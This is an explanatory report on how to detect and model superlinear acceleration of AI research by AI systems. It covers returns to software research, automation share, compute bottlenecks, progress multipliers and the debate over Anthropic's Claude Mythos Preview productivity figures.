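# Indicators of superlinear acceleration in AI-driven research

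## What would superlinear acceleration of AI research mean?

Superlinear acceleration of AI research happens when AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". It stayed speculative for decades. Leading AI companies now use their newest models in their own research, often before releasing them, but it is still unclear whether the gains compound or amount to a one-time increase in speed.

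In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed the question. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports two worries from the workshop: people would understand and control less of the research as AI took over more of it, and they would have less time to notice and respond to new capabilities. The participants broadly agreed that explosive acceleration was possible. They disagreed about how likely it was, and found that early data might not resolve their disagreement.

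### The steps of AI research

AI research covers all the work of improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and gathering data. They run the experiments, often across many machines, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. Toner and colleagues make a simpler distinction between the tasks of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, setting priorities, dividing computing power among projects) and those of research engineers (writing experiment code, fixing bugs, monitoring runs, building datasets).

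At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering. One researcher there said on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

More recent figures show that the help is uneven even within engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, now complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. AI can also exercise some scientific judgment. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could choose a better next step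 than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration*.

Uneven speedups matter because a project needs all of its steps. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that time to zero. The project still takes half as long as before, so research runs at most twice as fast, however good the coding agents become. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and it is one reason AI can dramatically change a researcher's working day while only modestly speeding up progress.

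### Effective compute and logarithmic scales

Models improve because companies train them with more computation, and because better algorithms, data and training methods make that computation more effective. Researchers combine the two as effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training computation multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. If a company uses four times as much computation as last year, and its new methods need only a third as much to reach any given capability level, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. The new model should perform as if the company had kept last year's methods and used twelve times the computation.

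Software progress is the growth of the efficiency term. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. This uncertainty makes acceleration hard to detect, because acceleration is a change in that rate.

The two terms are also hard to separate because some methods give larger efficiency gains as training runs grow. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company that only trains larger models can therefore appear to be making software progress.

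Because these quantities grow by multiplication, researchers usually plot them on logarithmic scales, where the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth, such as a tenfold increase every year, therefore appears as a straight line, and acceleration shows up only where the line bends upward.

### Three paths of progress

Take a company whose effective compute starts at 1 and doubles in the first year. The table follows it along three possible paths.

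| Path | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Doublings in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential progress | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One-off rise to a faster steady rate | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Compounding acceleration | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

All three series rise steeply on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic graph, steady progress is a straight line, the one-off rise is a line with a single kink, and compounding acceleration is a curve that keeps steepening. By year 5 the three are easy to tell apart. At the end of year 2, though, the one-off and compounding series are identical, so an observer would know that progress had sped up but not which path the company was on. In a weaker kind of one-off jump, one exceptional year raises the level and then the old pace returns (1,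 2, 8, 16, 32, 64).

The growth rate of AI capabilities has jumped at least once in recent years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number so that models from different periods can be compared. The best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method is enough to explain such a change, even without any feedback from AI into research.

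### Two senses of "superlinear"

"Superlinear" can mean that output grows more than in proportion to input, so that doubling research effort more than doubles progress. This relationship doesn't involve time, and a company with superlinear returns would still slow down if it cut its research budget far enough. The word can also mean that the rate of progress rises over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for a relationship that connects these two meanings, in which doubling AI capability more than doubles the speed at which capability grows.

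Superlinear acceleration here means that the rate of AI progress, counted in doublings per year, keeps rising because each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next. This happens only if AI's growing help outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Even a small rise qualifies, such as from 1 doubling a year to 1.1 and then 1.2, if AI's help caused it. "Recursive self-improvement", a common term in these debates, is broader. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases in which AI multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or in which the gains soon fade.

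### Three multipliers that are easy to confuse

The claim that AI makes research "twice as fast" can refer to any of three quantities. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful output a researcher produces with AI than without it. The software research multiplier is how many times faster software progresses with AI's help than without it. The *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, uses this sense in its "AI R&D progress multiplier", which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with AI to the speed with humans alone. The overall progress multiplier is how many times faster software and computation together improve capabilities than they did in some earlier period.

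Different measures of the same acceleration can give very different numbers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, this implies a researcher uplift of about 2.8. The corresponding speed-up of research as a whole is only about 1.8, because experiments need computation as well as people. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with these assumptions and with the conclusion, and that AI may write wordier code than people do.

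The software and overall multipliers also have different baselines. The software research multiplier compares current progress with what it would be without AI, while the overall progress multiplier compares it with past progress. Suppose that in a reference year computation doubles twice and software efficiency doubles once, giving three doublings of effective compute. The next year, AI's help raises software progress from one doubling to two, a software research multiplier of 2. If computation again doubles twice, the total is four doublings and the overall progress multiplier is 1.33. If money runs short and computation doubles only once, the total is three and the overall multiplier is 1, which indicates no acceleration. (This example ignores that scarce computation would also slow experiments.) The overall multiplier would also be 1.33 without AI's help if computation doubled three times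 and software efficiency once.

METR's best-known recent estimate of overall acceleration is that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). AI's share of that doubling is a separate estimate.

### Four kinds of indicator

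Inputs are the money, staff and computing power that go into research. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the number of researchers, how computing power is split between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. A shift of spending from salaries to AI agents shows that managers expect the agents to be useful, which is some evidence that they are. But inputs also rise and fall with how much investors are willing to spend.

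Activity indicators count the work itself: code, experiments and tasks delegated to AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by the company's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Such figures can rise very fast, but OpenAI concedes in its September post that overall progress will probably not keep up with them, because research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs" alongside a capability index. Counts of code and experiments are better classed as activity indicators, because a company can run twice as many experiments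 and learn little more from them.

Results are what the models can do. They are usually measured by capability indices, time horizons and pretraining loss. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Each measure is incomplete. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Results bear most directly on the question of acceleration, but they mix the effects of AI's help with those of everything else a company has changed.

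Wider economic effects include changes in jobs, hiring, productivity and investment. Toner and colleagues regard changes in employment outside the AI companies as an indirect signal of research automation. An economic downturn makes this signal even harder to interpret, because weak hiring may come from AI or from weak demand. Falling investment can also slow the growth of computing power and hide a real gain in research productivity.

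### Does it compound, and is AI the cause?

Evidence that research has accelerated does not establish that the acceleration compounds or that AI is causing it. Either could be true without the other. AI could speed up research just once, while ever-faster growth in spending could make progress accelerate year after year with little help from AI.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss raises both problems. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Their chart fits the data with two straight segments that meet in February 2026, which describes a single change in slope. Evidence of compounding would require the slope to steepen further after that, and the record since then covers less than a year.

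The cause is also disputed. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computation it had not previously used for pretraining. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but thinks the explanation should stand until someone offers a better one. METR was able to examine internal data at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This estimate does not show whether the pace will settle at its new level or keep rising.

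The workshop participants could explain almost any observation in a way that fit their expectations. Those who expected slow progress could say that AI had so far automated the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that the next obstacle was near. Those who expected fast progress could attribute any apparent obstacle to poor software tools that better ones would soon replace. One more jump in speed will not settle that disagreement. Several successive increases in the rate of progress would be much stronger evidence, provided there was reason to attribute each one to AI rather than to money, computation or a new method that people had devised.

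## When would AI's help with its own research compound?

Economists use one number, the returns to software research (r), to describe the balance between AI's growing help and the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time researchers' cumulative effort doubles.

### The condition when AI does all the research

Suppose researchers have put in 100 years of work and r is 2, so doubling that total would double software efficiency twice. Doubling efficiency once requires the total to grow by a factor of only 2^(1/r), here about 1.41, which takes 41 more years of work. The next doubling takes another 59 years of work, bringing the total from 141 to 200. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times the effort of the last.

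Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Whenever software efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort they supply per month doubles too. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort and gets it twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next ones take the following times:

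| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |

When r is 1, AI's growing help and the growing difficulty of research cancel out. When r is higher, each doubling of software efficiency is quicker than the last. If r is 2, the endless series of doublings would take only about 20 months in total, after which software would be infinitely efficient. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, a real process would run into some limit before then.

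When r is below 1, progress slows but can still be fast for a while. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the first software doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year.

Researchers working at the same time also duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for this, and for labour's limited role in research, by multiplying the exponent by a factor, with a middle estimate of 0.3. If r is 2, successive doublings then take 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months. The threshold is still 1, but the acceleration is much gentler.

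### When AI does only part of the work

People still do much of AI research, so doubling software efficiency less than doubles total research effort. Let s be the number of times effort doubles when software efficiency doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r × s is above 1. Under full automation, s is 1. If s is 0.5, r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

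The value of s can also shrink. If AI never learns to do some of the tasks, Amdahl's law limits the gain from making AI cheaper, and s falls towards 0. Even with r at 2, successive doublings then take 6, 8.5 and 12 months.

AI therefore has to keep taking over new tasks as well as becoming more efficient at the old ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) separately from efficiency (how much research it produces per unit of computation on those tasks). Each has its own returns, defined much like r, and progress accelerates without end only if both exceed 1. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research capacity at most about sixfold, however efficient it becomes. Expanding capability alone doesn't sustain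 acceleration either, because the company spreads the same computation over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), based on the growth of METR's time horizons and an assumption about how many research tasks are long. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), based on published estimates of algorithmic progress. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations, but the share ranges from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate. The model also omits any shortage of computation for experiments or training.

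Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether r × s already exceeds 1. They set r at 1 and split s into two parts: how much better software raises a model's capability, and how much higher capability raises research effort. They estimate the first part from the relationship between training computation and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On these figures, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

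The observed gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts r × s at roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, but they think the gain per point is rising.

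The conclusion depends heavily on r. The value of 1 assumes that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. If software efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, r is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, so the same 9% exceeds it.

Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Amdahl's law also applies to the computation used in training. If two processes use equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations, which they call "growth spurts", because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others.

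### When experiments need scarce computation

AI systems that do research need computation to test their ideas as well as to think. If better software lets a company run a thousand times as many of these systems, they still have to share the same machines for their experiments. How much this shortage limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computation to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computation.

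Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what follows once AI can replace human researchers:

- If the elasticity is above 1, enough good researchers can make up for scarce computation by planning their experiments better. In the long run s is 1, and the original threshold for r applies.
- If it is exactly 1, each input has a fixed weight and s equals the weight of labour. If labour has a third of the weight, r has to exceed 3.
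- If it is below 1, extra researchers end up queuing for machines and s falls towards 0. Progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computation look like good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, and so did the computation needed to test an idea at full scale. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computation, they got an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean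 that adding researchers does not speed up progress unless the number of experiments also rises.

The data are too weak to settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

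Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. More efficient software also reduces the computation needed for an experiment of any given size. A large AI workforce could catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, and concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as prompting.

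On the other hand, some algorithms show their full value only in large training runs, as the transformer did. Past researchers kept getting larger machines, and may have found easy improvements at each new scale. On fixed hardware, those easy improvements would run out.

### When training runs take months

In the arithmetic so far, doubling times depend only on r, but the largest models take months to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "generation time" for the time between a model and the better model it helps to build. If generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year, so progress can't become infinite by any particular date.

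A minimum training time rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but progress can still compound and accelerate. Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations bring one doubling of efficiency, then two, then three. The number of doublings per year keeps rising even though the training runs never get shorter.

Companies could also use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In an example from Forethought, a two-month training run becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. Forethought later simulated companies using part of their gains to train faster, and its broad conclusions did not change.

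Other work besides training also has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models are wrong to assume that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

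In Trammell's model, the outcome also depends on how quickly companies learn to use more researchers at once, for example through software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this ability grows as fast as the effective number of researchers, the usual threshold for r applies. If it grows more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion on fixed inputs, although an r below 1 still rules one out.

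### Estimates of r

The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes and record how much each accepted change improves the program's play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these gains into equivalent computing time and measures research effort by the number of tests. The resulting r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value of 1 or more is quite possible.

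For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress and the number of authors publishing relevant work. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision (90% range 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Epoch AI produced each estimate by updating a vague initial guess on a single data point, and it gives more weight to chess.

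The number of AI researchers that fit on a machine depends on how much compute it takes to run a model, but the computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train one, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the data needed for training.

Forethought starts from these results and judges that r for AI software is currently about 1 to 4, once it counts improvements in what models can do as well as in their cost. For a world in which hardware stops growing, it lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. Forethought's later paper reaches a middle estimate of 1.2 in several steps:

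| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get access to new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

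Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final figure. Several steps are rough judgements, and changing one can reverse the answer. For example, without the doubling for greater capability, the result is about 0.6.

The reduction for experiments is also small. Forethought's model gives labour half the weight in research. If computation and the number of researchers had grown equally fast in the past, that weight would imply cutting r by half at this step instead of by a quarter, as Forethought does, and the calculation would end at about 0.8. Forethought justifies the smaller cut by arguing that growing computation never let companies run more full-scale experiments, because the size of those experiments kept growing too.

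A more basic problem with all the historical estimates is that researchers, computation and data grew together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex ideas. If so, an analyst who credits researchers with all of the progress will overestimate what more researchers could do on fixed hardware.

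Even the amount of progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for annual software progress is twofold to fiftyfold, which corresponds to values of r from about 0.6 to 3.6 if research inputs triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues explain that dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs gives r only while software progress is steady. During an acceleration, the ratio understates r because software efficiency has not yet caught up with the surge in research inputs.

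The economist Charles Jones proposed the growth model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, where the number of researchers rises by a few per cent a year, but forecasters now apply it to an AI workforce that could multiply many times over within months. In its usual form, the model also assumes that enough researchers can make up for lower ability. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

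### How much progress could fit into a year?

Forethought uses its estimate of r to simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. In the simulation, each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that are as capable as the person and think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much labour, while its computing power stays constant. Forethought expects software progress to run between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a middle estimate of 8. From then on, r determines whether progress speeds up further, and r falls as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do.

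The resulting probability that AI makes more than three years of progress in one year is about 60%, and the probability that it makes more than ten is about 20%. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at recent rates, from software and computation together.

The three-year outcome doesn't require compounding. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress. A single eightfold rise in speed, with no further growth, would produce eight years of software progress in a year. With Forethought's middle values, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only slightly. Forethought separately estimates the probability that progress would keep speeding up after the initial jump, also at about 60%.

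The model's initial jump may be too large, because AI systems that can do most of the research will exist before systems that can do all of it, and they will already have found many of the easier improvements. Forethought acknowledges this and reports similar conclusions from a version with gradual automation. It describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little faith in the specific numbers.

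### Adding hardware and the wider economy

Hardware is unlikely to stay fixed, because better AI can help design and manufacture chips and can earn the money to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, models how research on software, hardware and general productivity interact. In the model, advances in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these two kinds of feedback exceeds the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

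Feedback loops can sustain acceleration together even if none is strong enough alone. In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues present, the strengths of the loops add up, and acceleration is sustained if the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade alone, but an investment loop of 0.3 would bring the total to 1.1, enough to sustain acceleration.

In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other fields lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. However, they calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI progress, and it is unclear how much of that progress came from research effort and how much from computation. The simulation also starts from full automation of software research, which no company has reached.

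Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Cunningham and colleagues say the loops that run through the wider economy are probably slower than the software loop. These loops are also more exposed to a downturn, because AI companies pay for much of their spending with investors' money.

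### Experiments that could test the feedback

An experiment could separate the effect of researchers from that of computation by changing one and holding the other fixed, whereas more historical data of the same kind won't separate them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and compare the teams' progress. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour.

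The easiest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Suppose they said twice the researchers would bring 20% more progress and doubling both would bring 80% more. Labour would have a weight of about 0.3, and full automation on fixed hardware would compound only if r were above 3. The answers would be guesses, and the effect of doubling a team may be a poor guide to the effect of multiplying it by 900.

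Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for the same length of time. The results would show at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and measure how much that size changes. Keeping the time fixed matters because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on, which would look like the effect of having too many agents.

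A randomised trial could also measure how much more research people do with a more capable model, which is the part of s that Cunningham and colleagues find hardest to estimate. Estimating the rate of software progress from that gain requires further assumptions. The small-scale experiments would not show whether their improvements still work in the largest training runs, and only a few companies have enough computing power to find out.

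## How is a software research multiplier calculated?

Analysts have to calculate the software research multiplier from things they can observe, because nobody can watch the same company do its research both with and without AI. Some start from the pace at which models improve and work out how much faster software must be progressing. Others start from how much more researchers get done with AI and work out how that affects software progress. Both use the same formulas, but in opposite directions.

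The best-known term for this multiplier, AI 2027's "AI R&D progress multiplier", dates from 2025 and covers only algorithmic progress. Anthropic's "overall progress multiplier" also includes computation, so a multiplier of 2 can be a much bigger claim in one source than in another.

### From overall progress to software progress

Suppose effective compute doubled six times in some past period, three times because of software and three times because of computation. Doubling the overall pace means twelve doublings in a period of the same length. If computation grows as before, it still supplies three of them, so software has to supply nine, which requires software progress to be three times as fast.

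If software supplied a fraction f of past progress and software progress is now m times as fast, overall progress is f × m + (1 − f) times as fast. Overall progress doubles when m equals (1 + f)/f, which is 3 when f is one half and 2.5 when f is two thirds.

Nobody knows f precisely. If training computation grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's range for annual software progress (twofold to fiftyfold) implies an f between a third and about three quarters. As f rises across that range, the required m falls from 4 to 2.4. The required m also depends on how much computation grows in the new period. If computation had doubled six times instead of three, software would have needed only six doublings, and m would be 2.

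### From software progress to researcher uplift

Software research needs labour and computation for experiments. A common way to combine them is a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power, or exponent, and multiplies the results. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. Labour's exponent is its weight in research. If it is 0.5 and computation stays the same, output grows with the square root of labour, so four times the labour doubles the output.

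With an exponent of a, a researcher uplift of U therefore gives a software research multiplier of U^a. Conversely, a multiplier of m requires an uplift of m^(1/a). The table gives the uplift needed to double overall progress.

| Labour's exponent (a) | Software supplied half of past progress (m = 3) | Software supplied two thirds (m = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
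| 0.7 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The productivity uplift needed to double overall progress varies by a factor of six to eight with the choice of exponent, but by less than two with the choice of software share. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses an exponent of 0.55 and a software share of two thirds, but also finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With the same software share, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast at an exponent of 0.3, 1.8 times at 0.55 and 2.1 times at 0.7, so people who agree on the uplift could still disagree about whether progress has doubled.

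There is little direct evidence about the exponent. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for machines, so much more thinking would not speed up progress enormously. These answers are evidence for a low exponent. But the interviewees were describing research as they did it at the time, and much faster researchers might choose different experiments.

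The formula also applies only to uplift measured as speed, which Greenblatt distinguishes from the benefit of having more people. Making everyone ten times as fast is worth much more than hiring ten times as many staff, because a larger workforce has to divide up the work and coordinate. Using an estimate of how many extra employees AI is worth would therefore overstate the uplift.

### When ideas get harder to find

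Greenblatt deliberately leaves diminishing returns out of the calculation. It gives the effect of an uplift at one moment, before faster research has used up the easier ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes diminishing returns. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity.

Cotra starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at the company had roughly doubled. For progress to double, software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. With an exponent of 0.5, the corresponding uplift is between 4 and 9.

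That would be enough to double progress on the first day. Keeping it doubled takes a larger uplift, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In the past, growth in staff and computation made up for this. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, but the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so the extra effort has to come from AI. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months of faster progress, though it could be substantially higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

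A rough calculation suggests that this correction could be even larger. Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research inputs normally have to triple every year to keep software progress steady. Software progress at 2.5 times its old pace then requires inputs to grow by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, every year. Staff and computation supply a factor of 3, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of about 5, which is about 1.5 over three months. With an exponent of 0.5, the uplift has to rise by a factor of 1.5 squared, from 6.3 to about 14.

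AI's help can therefore be growing even when the pace of progress is steady. If progress stays at twice its old rate for a year, and computation grows no faster than before, the uplift must have been rising all year. A fixed uplift would speed up progress at first, but the effect would gradually fade.

The correction also distinguishes how much faster software progresses than it would without AI from how much faster it progresses than it used to, which are the same at first. With an uplift of 10 and an exponent of 0.5, software progresses about 3.2 times as fast as it would without AI, so the software research multiplier is about 3.2. But it might be progressing only 2.5 times as fast as it used to, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. In that case, removing AI would leave progress about a fifth slower than its old pace.

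### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

These formulas were central to a disagreement in April 2026, when Anthropic published the system card, a report on testing and safety, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company had asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. Anthropic concluded that its overall progress multiplier was below 2, and estimated that reaching 2 would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times as large. This mattered because the company uses a doubling of overall progress as a threshold for judging the risks of automated research.

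Greenblatt doubted both claims and thought a genuine fourfold uplift was very unlikely. Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering work alone, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the figure were 4, Greenblatt would expect AI that can automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4 years.

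The claim that doubling progress would take ten times as much seemed to err in the other direction, by making the threshold look too far away. Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of only about 5.3 to double progress, and Greenblatt believed that the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, would require about 8. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

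Anthropic's claim makes sense if labour has a low exponent. An uplift of 40 doubles overall progress when the exponent is 0.25 (if software supplied two thirds of past progress) or 0.30 (if it supplied half). Both are about the lowest Greenblatt finds plausible. Kwa notes that Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders can't check whether it used an exponent this low. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic may instead have meant an uplift of 40 as staff would report it in its survey, which could correspond to a much smaller real effect if staff overstate their uplift.

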